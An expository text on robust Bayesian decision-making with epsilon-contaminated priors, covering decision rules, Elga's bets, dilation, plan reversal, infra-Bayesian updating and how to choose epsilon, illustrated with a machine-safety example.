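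Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, distinguish applying the rule to whole plans before seeing the data from applying it to the set of posteriors afterwards, as here. The two can recommend different acts, so an agent may abandon a plan once evidence arrives. They also warn that the worst case after the data may come from a prior that fits the data very poorly. The range then reflects that prior's conflict with the data more than a real sensitivity. They suggest, as one remedy, dropping priors that give the data too low a probability. The machine example doesn't need this remedy, because the worst contaminated prior gives the light a probability of about 0.26, compared with 0.23 under the base prior.

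### Rival rules

In the omission problem, running the machine after the warning is worth between −0.21 and +0.33, so neither act is best under every prior. Other rules differ from the worst-case rule here.

Under minimax regret, which Savage suggested, the agent chooses the act with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an act falls short of the best available one. Under the least favorable prior, running the machine is 0.21 worse than leaving it off. Under the most favorable prior, leaving it off is 0.33 worse than running it. Running has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent runs the machine.

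That calculation compares each act with the best choice for someone who knows the right prior. Another version compares it with the best choice for someone who knows whether the machine is safe. Running the machine then has a regret of 3 if it is unsafe, and leaving it off has a regret of 1 if it is safe. The highest expected regret is 0.91 for running it and 0.83 for leaving it off, so leaving it off is the better choice under this version.

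Regret also depends on acts that the agent doesn't choose. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays 3 if the machine is unsafe and loses 1 if it is safe. In the first version of the rule, the maximum regrets become 0.41 for running the machine, 0.33 for leaving it off and 0.67 for taking the bet. Adding the bet makes the agent leave the machine off, even though the agent turns the bet down. Ellsberg notes that, for this kind of reason, minimizing regret violates Savage's requirement of a complete ordering of acts.

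The agent can choose its own degree of caution by ranking acts on a weighted average of their worst and best expected payoffs. Economists call this α-maxmin, and it resembles an older rule by Leonid Hurwicz that averages the worst and best payoffs rather than expected payoffs. The agent runs the machine if the weight on the worst case is below about 62%. The evidence doesn't determine whether the weight should be 50% or 70%, so the agent must justify the weight as well as ε.

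Other rules only eliminate acts. Chandler defines two of them exactly in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. An act is E-admissible if there is a prior in the class under which it does at least as well as every alternative. It is maximal if, for each alternative, there is a prior in the class, possibly a different one each time, under which it does at least as well as that alternative. After the warning, both rules permit either running the machine or leaving it off.

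| Rule | Something left out | Something put in | Possibly both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Leave off | Run | Leave off |
| Equal weight on worst and best | Run | Run | Run |
| Regret relative to knowing the prior | Run | Run | Run |
| Regret relative to knowing the state | Leave off | Run | Run |
| E-admissibility or maximality | Either | Run | Either |

Every rule runs the machine in the insertion problem, because no prior in the pari-mutuel class favors leaving it off.

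The two permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, can give different results when there are three acts. Suppose the bet is still available and leaving the machine off now costs 0.05 in storage. Under any prior, either running the machine or taking the bet has an expected payoff of at least 0, so leaving the machine off is never the best act and is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because it does better than running under some priors and better than the bet under others. The worst-case rule chooses it, since its worst expected payoff is −0.05, compared with −0.21 for running and −0.33 for the bet.

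Paying for storage is best under no prior, so it looks bad for the worst-case rule to select it. The rule does so only when the agent can't randomize. If the agent can toss a coin between running the machine and taking the bet, the toss has an expected payoff of 0 under every prior, and the rule prefers it to paying for storage.

An agent can also use a permissive rule and the worst-case rule together. In a later paper with Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Gilboa and Schmeidler call a preference for one act over another objectively rational if the act does at least as well under every prior in a set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility over the set is at least as high as the other's. The unanimous standard is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle cases like the machine. The worst-case rule settles them and never contradicts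 a unanimous ranking, because an act that does at least as well under every prior also does at least as well in its worst case.

### How likely is the worst case?

One complaint about the worst-case rule is that it ignores how probable the worst outcome is. Suppose the machine example has a third hypothesis, that the machine will explode, with a base probability of one in a million. With ε at 5% and no warning light, the omission score for running the machine is negative if the loss from an explosion would exceed about 15 units. As with the one-in-a-million catastrophe earlier, the base probability hardly affects this figure. In the insertion problem, the loss would have to be about 750,000 units to stop the agent from running the machine.

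Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage's axioms asking why anyone would count the worst possibilities twice, when the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. The cautious person replies that the estimate is based on very little information, and that the rule favors acts whose expected payoff depends little on which distribution is right.

This reply is good if the low probability is itself in doubt, since an expert who overlooked explosions would also have given them one in a million or less. But if the agent has examined explosions carefully and doubts some other part of its prior, the reply is weak, because allowing an arbitrary contaminant ignores that work. Such an agent can use a density-bounded class to cap the probability of an explosion. Without a cap, anyone who can think of a severe enough disaster can stop the agent from acting.

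### A distribution over contaminants

A precise Bayesian would instead object that the agent usually handles uncertainty with probabilities and could do the same for the unknown q. It could put a distribution over the possible contaminants, average them into a single prior, and maximize expected payoff.

For the machine, this means choosing a probability w that the free 5% belongs on "unsafe" rather than "safe". If w is 50%, the prior for "unsafe" is 7.25% and running the machine after the warning is worth +0.05, so the agent runs it. If w were above 59%, the agent would leave it off. The precise method gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on whether w, an invented number, is 50% or 60%.

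For this choice, the worst-case agent acts as if w were 1, and the precise Bayesian can object that this number is invented too. If w is really 10%, running is worth +0.27, and the agent gives this up every time the light comes on. But the agent doesn't believe that w is 1. If it were considering the bet against the machine, it would put the free mass on "safe" instead. The weights in Ellsberg's example also depend on the bet. With ρ at 1/4, black gets a weight of 1/12 when the person would win on it and 7/12 when they would lose. Ellsberg calls this conservatism rather than pessimism, because the person doesn't expect the worst and only acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies.

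Which side has the better case depends on where q comes from. If the error is an honest oversight and the agent has some record of past oversights, the record is evidence about w, and ignoring it lowers the agent's expected payoff. If an adversary chooses q and knows how the agent decides, he can get the machine running by deleting reports of danger when w is fixed below 59%, but not when the agent uses the worst-case rule.

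### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent can't have a range of probabilities. He considers an agent who is offered two bets on a proposition H, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows that both bets are coming and that its opinion of H won't change. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga holds that a rational agent must accept at least one.

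Suppose the agent's probability for H runs from 10% to 80%. The lowest expected payoff is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. A worst-case agent that considers each bet separately refuses both, and so gives up the $5 that the two together guarantee. No agent with a single prior would do that. Elga considers rules that avoid this result by using one point in the range, such as its midpoint. He objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is strange for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true.

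Chandler replies that Elga has not shown that the worst-case rule fails his test. An agent that knows about bet B should take its own later choice into account when it considers bet A. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and end with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B guarantees it $5. Working backwards from these later choices, the worst-case agent takes both bets. This reasoning works only if the agent counts the bet it already holds when it judges the next one.

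Elga admits that his only argument for his premise is to invite the reader to picture someone who refuses both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, agrees that an acceptable rule handles the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate sequence of bets that is harder to handle.

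Epsilon-contamination also limits the certain gain an agent can miss in Elga's example. Before any data, the range for H is only ε wide, and an agent that judges the bets separately refuses both only if the range is wider than 20 percentage points. With ε at 5%, the example would need bets such as ones that lose $10 or win $11, and the agent would forgo $1 by refusing both. In general, the certain gain it can miss from such a pair is less than ε times the sum of what one bet can win and what it can lose. The objection is a good reason to evaluate bets together, but a much weaker reason to treat a doubtful prior as exact.

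### Payoffs without a floor

An act whose payoff has no lower limit scores minus infinity, so the rule rejects it in favor of any act whose payoff has a lower limit. The rule also can't rank two acts whose payoffs both lack one, even if one act is plainly better.

Putting a floor under the payoffs solves this formally. But the score includes ε times the floor, so uncertainty about whether the worst loss is 100 or 10,000 affects the decision as much as ε does. Sometimes the situation sets a real floor, as when an investor with limited liability can lose only the stake, or a machine can destroy only what is within its reach. When the floor is only a convenient round number, the score is arbitrary too.

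The alternative is to limit the contaminant. Giacomini and colleagues use priors within a fixed relative entropy of a benchmark prior. Relative entropy measures how far a prior is from the benchmark, and it is infinite if the prior gives probability to something the benchmark excludes. Suppose the payoff equals an unknown quantity whose benchmark prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Within a relative entropy of 0.05, the lowest expected payoff is about −0.32, even though the payoff itself has no lower limit. This bound on the expected payoff depends on the benchmark having thin tails, and it does not protect the agent against a hazard to which the benchmark gives no probability.

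The insertion problem is less prone to an infinite worst case. A clean prior can give any event at most 1/(1−ε) times its probability under the held prior, so the worst expected payoff is finite whenever the expected absolute payoff under the held prior is finite.

Data can also reduce the omission problem. After an observation, an extreme payoff matters only if the payoff grows at least as fast as the likelihood shrinks. In the normal-prior example, with ε at 10% and an arbitrary contaminant, the lowest expected payoff is minus infinity before any data. After a single measurement of 0 with an error standard deviation of 1, it is about −0.09.

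## Evidence that widens the bounds

The warning light widened the agent's range for "safe", but the range would have narrowed if the light had stayed off. For some other events, the range widens whatever the result of an experiment, and the agent knows this in advance. Statisticians call this dilation. An event dilates if, after every possible outcome, its lower probability is lower than before and its upper probability is higher.

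### Two coins

The standard example of dilation is the pair of fair coins with an unknown connection that caused problems for exact bounds earlier. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) takes the example from a 1991 book by Walley and uses two flips of one coin.

Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half under every prior. Suppose the first flip lands heads. Under one prior the second flip always matches the first, so a second heads is certain, and under another it always differs, so a second heads is impossible. The probability of heads on the second flip therefore ranges from 0 to 1. If the first flip lands tails, the two priors' probabilities are reversed and the range is the same.

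Constantinos Goutis, in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, explains that the agent knew little about the two flips jointly to begin with. This ignorance did not show in the agent's initial probability for the second flip, which is exactly one half however the flips are connected. Once the agent sees the first flip, the probability for the second depends on that connection.

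### Dilation in a contamination class

Suppose two events A and B are independent under the base prior, each with probability 0.5, and ε is 10%. The contaminant may put its mass on any of the four combinations of A and B. Before the agent checks B, the range for A is 0.45 to 0.55. If B turns out to be true, Huber's formula gives

lower probability of A = (0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.225 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.41

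upper probability of A = (0.225 + 0.1) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.59.

If B turns out to be false, the range is the same.

Under the base prior alone, B is irrelevant to A. But learning B removes half of the base prior's mass and perhaps none of the contaminant's. Pelessoni and Vicig show that the updated class is another contamination class, whose ε is the largest share of the posterior that the contaminant can have. Here ε rises from 10% to about 18%. It rises whenever B was uncertain, so the range for A widens after either outcome, provided that the outcome doesn't determine whether A is true. Dilation also requires the new range to contain the old one, which fails when the evidence bears strongly on A, because the range then shifts.

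Wasserman and Seidenfeld give the exact condition. Let d be π0(A and B) − π0(A)π0(B), which is zero when A and B are independent. If d is positive, A dilates exactly when ε is larger than both

d ÷ [π0(A)π0(not B)] and d ÷ [π0(not A)π0(B)].

If d is negative, the same condition applies with B and "not B" swapped and d replaced by its absolute value. When A and B both have probability 0.5, the threshold is four times the absolute value of d. If ε is also 10%, A dilates as long as learning whether B is true would leave A's probability under the base prior between 0.45 and 0.55.

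If the base prior is continuous, some pair of events is exactly independent, so some event dilates however small ε is. If an experiment with many outcomes dilates an event in a contamination class, so does some yes-or-no version of that experiment, which makes dilation easier to test for. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman developed these results in *Divisive Conditioning* (1997) and also studied how far a range dilates. In the contamination class, how much the range widens depends only on ε and the base probability of the outcome, not on which event dilates.

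The other classes of priors behave differently in the same example.

| Class | Range for A before checking B | Range for A after either outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε at 10% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Pari-mutuel, ε at 10% | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Total-variation ball, ε at 10% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Density-ratio, k at 1.22 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

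The density-ratio class does not dilate, because it limits relative odds and learning B does not change the odds between the remaining possibilities. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that density-ratio classes are the only ones among the usual neighborhoods of a uniform prior that never dilate, so dilation depends on the shape of the class, not its size.

Adding independent coin flips removes this immunity. Wasserman and Seidenfeld also prove that if any event in a class has a range of probabilities, an agent can use coin flips independent of it to construct another event that dilates. Stewart and Nielsen give a simple case in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. An event G has a probability of 0.1 under one prior and 0.9 under another, and a fair coin is independent of G under both. The coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G is true, or lands tails and G is false. Before the flip, a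 match has probability one half under both priors. Once the result of the flip is known, the probability of a match is 0.1 under one prior and 0.9 under the other.

### Irrelevant details and trusted likelihoods

In a contamination class, enough irrelevant evidence can greatly widen the bounds. Suppose the agent watches a series of fair coin flips that are independent of A under the base prior, and the contaminant may put its mass on any sequence of flips. After three flips the range for A is 0.26 to 0.74, and after ten it is 0.004 to 0.996. The range widens because the base prior gave the observed ten-flip sequence a probability of only 1 in 1,024, while the contaminant may have given it probability 1.

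Ten coin flips that are irrelevant to A should not erase nearly everything an agent knew about A. They do so here because the agent's 10% distrust applies to all its beliefs at once, including its belief that the coins are fair and irrelevant. If the agent requires every contaminant to keep the coins fair and independent of A, the range for the probability of A stays at 0.45 to 0.55 however many flips it sees.

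For the same reason, the warning light can't dilate the range for "safe". The contaminant in that example could change the prior probability that the machine is safe, but not the chance of the light coming on when the machine is safe or when it is unsafe. The light therefore multiplies the odds of "safe" by the same number under every prior, so both ends of the range move in the same direction. The earlier large-sample results also relied on a trusted likelihood.

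Dilation can occur even with a trusted likelihood when a hypothesis covers many possible values. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider a coin with an unknown chance of heads and divide the possible chances into equal intervals. The prior fixes the probability of each interval but not how that probability is spread within it. With ten intervals, each has a probability of exactly 10%, and one toss dilates only the middle two. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, the range becomes 7.4% to 10.9% after heads and 9.3% to 13.0% after tails. With narrower intervals, dilation still affects at most the middle two, so it matters less as the prior becomes more precise.

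### Paying not to look

Suppose a ticket costs 0.43 and pays 1 if A is true. Before checking B, the agent's lowest expected profit is 0.45 − 0.43 = 0.02, so an agent following the worst-case rule buys the ticket. After checking B, the lowest expected profit is about −0.02 whether B turned out true or false, so the agent refuses it.

An agent that foresees this can buy now and score 0.02, or look at B first and end up with nothing. It would give up anything up to 0.02 to avoid looking. Stewart and Nielsen mention a name for what an agent gives up to avoid information, "negative tuition", which they credit to Kadane and colleagues.

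An agent with a single prior never has a reason to pay it. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If the agent decides now, it chooses one act for all outcomes. If it looks first, it can choose the best act for each outcome separately. So

sum over outcomes of π(outcome) × (highest expected payoff given the outcome)

is at least as large as the highest expected payoff of any act chosen now. It is strictly larger if some outcome with positive probability would make a different act better than the one the agent would choose now. In the genetic example with a 1% base rate, the treatment isn't worth buying for someone who hasn't taken the test. A free test comes back positive 1.98% of the time, and treatment is then worth 4, so the test is worth about 0.08.

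The theorem assumes that getting the information takes no money or time and doesn't mean giving up other opportunities. It also assumes that the agent has the same acts available afterwards, and that looking doesn't itself change the payoffs, as it does for someone who learns the ending of a film before watching it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without such qualifications. The agent must also be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that if it isn't sure, rationality can require it to turn down free, relevant information.

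The worst-case agent can meet all those conditions and still prefer not to look, because it doesn't have a single prior. Good's proof uses the fact that an act's expected payoff now is an average of its expected payoffs after the possible outcomes. The lowest expected payoffs don't average this way. In the example, the lower probability of A is 0.45 now but about 0.41 after either outcome.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld express the conflict as a principle that dilation violates: if a bet would be unacceptable by a clear margin after every outcome, it is unacceptable now. The ticket breaks this principle. They find it curious that Walley requires the mirror image, that a bet acceptable by a clear margin after every outcome is acceptable now, but does not object to violations of their version. (Isaac Levi and Seidenfeld had put the problem of dilation to Good himself, who replied in a 1974 paper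 with the title *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*.)

### Who moves first

No single contaminant can make the ticket a bad buy after both outcomes. The table shows the results of assigning the untrusted 10% to the combinations in which A is false.

| Where the contaminant puts its mass | Chance of B | Chance of A if B is true | Chance of A if B is false | Chance of A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
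| All on "B without A" | 55% | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| All on "neither A nor B" | 45% | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| Half on each | 50% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The agent scores the ticket using the first row after learning that B is true and the second row after learning that B is false. It therefore assigns the same 10% to two different contaminants, which can't both be real. Any single contaminant must leave A with an overall probability of at least 45%, so if it puts A below 45% after one outcome, it must put A above 45% after the other.

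Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe this as a difference between two games against a bookmaker who picks a distribution from the set. In one, he picks before he learns B, and in the other he picks afterwards. If he picks before, buying the ticket whatever B is guarantees an expected profit of at least 0.02. If he picks afterwards, he can hold the expected profit to about −0.02. An agent reverses its plans when it plans for one game and later acts as if it were playing the other.

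If the error entered the prior once, before the evidence, the contaminant is the same whether B turns out to be true or false. The agent should therefore judge a plan that covers both outcomes against one contaminant at a time, rather than assume the worst contaminant for each outcome. Once B turns out to be true, 0.41 is still a correct lower probability, because the agent doesn't know where the contaminating mass is, and it may be on "B without A". If an adversary can alter the agent's beliefs again after seeing B, 0.41 is the right figure to plan with from the start.

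### Remedies for plan reversal

The most direct remedy is to use the worst-case rule to choose a complete plan before looking at B, and then follow it. The best plan here is to buy the ticket whatever B is, which scores 0.02. If the agent keeps to this plan, looking at B does not lower its score.

The drawback is that the agent's choice after seeing B depends on what would have happened if B had been false. Suppose the seller offers the ticket only if B is true. The plan to buy it then scores about −0.01, because the contaminant can put all its mass on "B without A" and no other outcome now makes up for the loss. So the agent refuses the ticket, even though the ticket and the evidence about A are the same as before. Its choice changes only because the seller would not have offered the ticket if B had been false. Planning also requires the agent to anticipate the evidence. With 20 yes-or-no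 observations, a complete plan has to cover about a million histories.

Another remedy is to change the set of priors so that it is rectangular, as Epstein and Schneider (2003) require in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that can be built by taking the probability of B, the probability of A given B, and the probability of A given "not B" from its members, possibly different ones. A single prior can then give the worst case both after B and after "not B", so worst-case plans are consistent over time and free information never does harm.

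Making the contamination class rectangular widens the initial range for A from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59. The agent no longer changes its mind after checking B, but only because it now refuses from the start a ticket that was a good buy under every prior in the original class. The new set also contains priors that a 10% contaminant could not produce. A contamination class would need an ε of about 26% to include them all. The set also depends on what the agent expects to observe, so an agent that plans to check B must start with different beliefs about A from one that doesn't. The rectangular class is a good solution if the adversary moves after the evidence, but it is too cautious against a contaminant that is already in place.

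A cruder option is to ignore B. Grünwald and Halpern argued in an earlier paper, *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), that an agent with a set of probabilities can sometimes do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who encountered dilation in an expert system, also suggested not gathering the information that caused it. For the ticket, ignoring B gives the same result as the best plan, but it works badly when B matters. If the base probability of A were 0.9 when B is true and 0.1 when B is false, ignoring B would still score 0.02, while buying the ticket only if B is true would score about 0.17. To decide reliably which evidence to ignore, the agent must therefore compare plans anyway.

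Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability also updates selectively. Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Demystifying Dilation* that it avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which puts it in conflict with Bayes' rule.

### The infra-Bayesian update

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2020 series of essays by AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, changes what an agent remembers when it updates, so that it can keep its original plan without storing the whole plan. Ordinary updating deletes the possibilities that the evidence rules out and then rescales each prior so that its probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling hides how well each prior predicted the evidence. Deleting possibilities also loses the payoffs the agent would have received in them.

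An infra-Bayesian agent stores two things for each prior. One is the prior's mass on the possibilities that remain, and the other is an offset, which is the expected payoff that the prior assigns to the possibilities that have gone. The agent scores an act by adding the two payoffs under each prior and taking the lowest total. (Kosoy and Appel also rescale the results, but by the same amount for every prior, so the ranking of acts stays the same.)

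Suppose B turns out to be true, and the agent would have bought the ticket if B had been false. Only the two contaminants that count against A affect the lowest totals.

| Where the contaminant puts its mass | Payoff from buying, with B true | Offset, with B false | Total if it buys | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on "B without A" | −0.0115 | 0.0315 | 0.02 | 0.0315 |
| All on "neither A nor B" | 0.0315 | −0.0115 | 0.02 | −0.0115 |

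The lowest total is 0.02 for buying and −0.0115 for refusing, so the agent buys, as it planned. If the seller would have offered nothing when B was false, every offset is zero. The lowest total is then −0.0115 for buying and 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses, again as it planned. For an agent with a single prior, the offset adds the same number to every act, so the method gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

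The agent still needs to know what it would have done and received if B had been false, since the offset depends on this. The update also doesn't give a range of probabilities for A that the agent could report to someone else or use in an unrelated decision. Those uses still require the ordinary range for A after B, which is 0.41 to 0.59.

### Whether dilation is a fault

Some philosophers regard dilation as a reason to reject ranges of probability. They argue that if an agent can tell in advance that any result will make it less certain, something is wrong with its way of representing uncertainty. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that an event B can dilate another event A only if the agent's evidence leaves open some interaction between them. If A is independent of B under every prior in the set, B can't dilate A.

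They think the most striking examples seem paradoxical because people confuse different kinds of independence. With a single prior, two events are independent exactly when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. With a set of priors, this equivalence can fail. In Stewart and Nielsen's example, the coin is independent of G but not of whether it matches G, though it is easy to assume both. Under the prior that gives G a probability of 0.9, heads makes a match much more likely, and under the other prior, much less likely. Learning how the coin landed is therefore informative, but the agent doesn't know whether it makes a match more or less likely.

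This is a good defence of the wider range but a weaker defence of paying to avoid B. An agent can accept that its range for A should widen and still object to a decision rule that makes it abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

How long dilation lasts depends on what the set of priors represents. Wasserman and Seidenfeld, following Levi, distinguish an agent that has precise beliefs but hasn't fully stated them from an agent whose beliefs really are a range. More questions can shrink the set for the first agent and make dilation fade, but they can't remove it for the second, whose range is already a complete account of its beliefs. It is also hard to narrow the set by asking more questions when someone may have tampered with the prior, since the agent would answer from the same possibly corrupted beliefs.

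Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed a general test for dilation. It requires A and an outcome to be negatively correlated under all the priors that give A nearly its lowest probability after that outcome, and positively correlated under all those that give A nearly its highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, show that every case of dilation passes this test but some other cases do too. In their counterexample, the set consists of two priors and all mixtures of them. The range for A is 0.25 to 0.625 at first, 0.27 to 0.83 after one outcome and 0.06 to 0.92 after the other. It widens both times, but A doesn't dilate because the range after the first outcome doesn't reach down to 0.25. In their proof, Pedersen and Wheeler confused a prior's probability for A before the outcome with its probability afterwards.

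The defence based on independence survives their correction because it relies only on the half of the test that is true. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's condition for yes-or-no experiments also still holds. For experiments with more than two outcomes, one sufficient condition for the bounds on A to widen whatever happens is that each outcome is negatively correlated with A under some prior that gives A its lowest initial probability, and positively correlated with A under some prior that gives A its highest.

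Dilation concerns one event at a time, but an agent may care more about its overall uncertainty. Stewart and Nielsen measure overall uncertainty by the greatest total-variation distance between any two priors in the set. An experiment distends the set if this distance grows whichever outcome occurs. Stewart and Nielsen consider distention, rather than dilation, the proper short-run contrast to convergence, because the standard theorems on how opinions converge with enough shared evidence use the same distance.

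Neither dilation nor distension implies the other. In the coin example, the distance between the two priors stays at 0.8 after the coin lands, although the probability of a match dilates. In another example, the distance grows from 0.10 to either 0.17 or 0.11, and no event dilates. In a contamination class with an arbitrary contaminant, the greatest distance is ε. Since ε rises after every uncertain outcome, any experiment distends the class if each outcome leaves at least two possibilities open. For example, checking B raises the greatest distance from 0.10 to 0.18 whether or not B is true.

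## How large epsilon should be

Nobody observes ε, and small differences in it can change the decision, so it isn't enough to say that the prior is "mostly right". After the warning light, an agent that may have left something out of its prior runs the machine if ε is 2% and leaves it off if ε is 5%.

### Asking for a number

An analyst could estimate ε by naming something the prior practically excludes and asking for the longest odds the person would offer against it. This is more concrete than asking what share of the prior is wrong, which is hard to answer because people don't experience a prior as something with shares. Under arbitrary contamination, a hypothesis with almost no base probability has an upper probability of about ε. Walley reads an upper probability as a rate for betting against a hypothesis, so someone with an upper probability of 5% would offer odds of up to 19 to 1 against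 it.

The choice of ε depends on which possibility the analyst names. An engineer might offer odds of 19 to 1 against an undiscovered type of fault, which implies an ε of 5%, and 100,000 to 1 against a ghost in the machine, which implies an ε of about 0.001%. A class that allows an arbitrary contaminant has only one ε. The larger value is safer, but it also gives the ghost an upper probability of 5%.

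The answer also depends on how many quantities the question covers. Suppose an expert states priors for 20 quantities and thinks each prior has an independent 5% chance of being no guide at all. The chance that all 20 are sound is only 36%, so the joint prior needs an ε of 64%. An expert asked directly about the joint prior would probably give a much smaller number.

Asking how many of 100 priors produced in the same way would be useless should give a more stable answer, because past cases can help to answer it. If 2 of the expert's 40 earlier priors failed badly, and every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate is 3/42, or about 7%. This is a reasonable way to set ε for honest errors, but it doesn't work against an adversary who can corrupt one prior in 40, because he will choose the one that matters most to him.

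### A guarantee about error rates

Another approach is to make ε large enough that the agent's conclusions have a known error rate. An ε of 5% isn't large enough for the machine. The light stays dark for one in five unsafe machines, and when it does, the upper probability of "unsafe" is 2.6%. An agent that rules out hypotheses with upper probabilities below 5% would therefore clear a fifth of all unsafe machines.

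Walley requires that, whichever hypothesis is true, the chance of getting data that give it an upper posterior of α or less is at most α. He requires this for every α up to a limit α0, which he sets at 0.1 because only low values count as evidence against a hypothesis. He proves that the requirement holds whenever

ε ≥ 1/(2−α0),

which is 10/19, or about 53%, for α0 = 0.1.

The proof is short. Let θ be the true hypothesis, let L(θ) be the probability of the data under it, and let m0 be the probability of the data under the base prior. As before, k is ε/(1−ε). Putting all the free mass on θ gives

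upper posterior of θ ≥ kL(θ) ÷ [m0 + kL(θ)].

The right side leaves out any probability that the base prior itself gives to θ, which could only raise the upper posterior. If the upper posterior is at most α, rearranging gives

L(θ) ≤ c × m0, where c = α ÷ [k(1−α)].

So any data set that misleads the agent in this way is at most c times as probable under θ as under the base prior. The chance of being misled when θ is true is the sum of these data sets' probabilities under θ, so it is at most c times their total probability under the base prior. That total can't exceed 1, so the chance of being misled is at most c. This is no larger than α if k is at least 1/(1−α), and k = 1/(1−α0) is large enough for every α up to α0. Converting k back to ε gives the theorem.

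The proof uses the model and the base prior only through L(θ) and m0, and the only fact it uses about these is that the probabilities of all possible data sets sum to 1. The threshold is therefore the same for every model and base prior. The base prior can even put all its mass on one wrong hypothesis, provided that this hypothesis gives every possible data set a positive probability.

The guarantee extends to sets of hypotheses. If an agent reports a set with a lower posterior probability of at least 95%, the set contains the truth at least 95% of the time. This holds whatever rule the experimenter used to decide when to stop collecting data. In one of Walley's examples, someone draws five marbles that aren't red and then a red one. The usual test of whether at least half the marbles are red gives a p-value of 0.109 if the plan was to draw six marbles, but 0.031 if it was to stop at the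 first red one. The contamination bounds are the same under both plans.

With only a few hypotheses, a smaller ε can be enough. For r hypotheses and a base prior that treats them equally, Walley's threshold is

(r − 2 + α0) ÷ [(r − 1)(2 − α0)].

At α0 = 0.1 this is 47% for ten hypotheses, 29% for three and 1/19, or about 5%, for two. The figure for two is so low because an even base prior already gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and the general proof does not use this fact. The machine also has two hypotheses, but its base prior gives only 5% to "unsafe", so the same argument requires an ε of about 50% to cover every possible kind of evidence. For this particular light, any ε above 27% is enough.

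An ε above one half makes the agent very cautious. Every hypothesis starts with an upper probability above one half, so the agent won't bet against any of them at even money. In the marble example, the probability that at least half the marbles are red is 6% under a uniform base prior, but its upper bound is 46%. It would take 12 draws with only one red marble to bring the upper bound below 5%. For normal measurements, Walley's 95% intervals are always at least 1.25 times as wide as the standard ones. Choosing a smaller α0 hardly helps, because the threshold never falls below one half. For continuous parameters, no smaller ε works for every model.

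Walley prefers a weaker guarantee. For yes-or-no data, he recommends a much smaller set of priors whose one-sided conclusions still have valid error rates under most ordinary stopping rules. In the marble example, this set lowers the upper bound from 0.46 to 0.109.

An ε of 10/19 also doesn't measure how doubtful a prior is, since a careful prior and a careless one get the same value. The theorem covers only the omission problem, because the proof puts all the free mass on the true hypothesis. In the pari-mutuel class, a true hypothesis with a held probability of one in a million can't rise above two in a million unless ε exceeds one half, so weak evidence can leave its upper posterior tiny.

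### What surprising data can reveal

It seems natural to use the data to check whether the prior is bad. Prior-data conflict occurs when the data would be surprising if the prior were right. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* considers inferences based on how much the data raise or lower the probability of each hypothesis. It finds that small changes to the prior have little effect on these inferences unless there is prior-data conflict, in which case the effect may be large.

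So the agent can learn from a conflict that ε matters, but not how large ε is. Under the base prior in the intelligence test, about one child in 2,300 scores 160 or more. A score of 160 might mean that the prior was wrong, that the test went wrong or that the child is exceptional, and the agent can't tell which from the score alone.

Estimating ε from the score doesn't work either. The probability of the data, (1−ε)m0 + εm_q, is linear in ε, so the best-fitting ε is always 0 or 1 unless m0 = m_q. If the contaminant may be any distribution, some choice always predicts the data at least as well as the base prior does, so the best fit is ε = 1 even for an ordinary score. A Bayesian who fixes q and puts a uniform prior on ε starts with a mean ε of 1/2, and one data set can't raise that mean above 2/3, however surprising the data are.

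A planted belief can also make the data less surprising. For the patient with the planted 1%, a positive test had a probability of about 2%, compared with about 1% under the clean prior. A check for conflict between the prior and the data would therefore have favored the corrupted prior by two to one. Such checks detect priors that predicted the data badly, and an adversary who can guess what the agent will observe can avoid planting one.

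### Weights in clinical trials

Medical statisticians routinely choose a number like ε. In a small trial, they often supplement the placebo group with results from earlier trials. A meta-analytic-predictive prior turns those results into a prediction for the new placebo group, allowing for differences between trials. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, the robust version, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014, mixes this prediction with a vague prior. The weight on the vague prior corresponds to ε, but the vague prior is a fixed q, so the result is a single posterior rather than a range.

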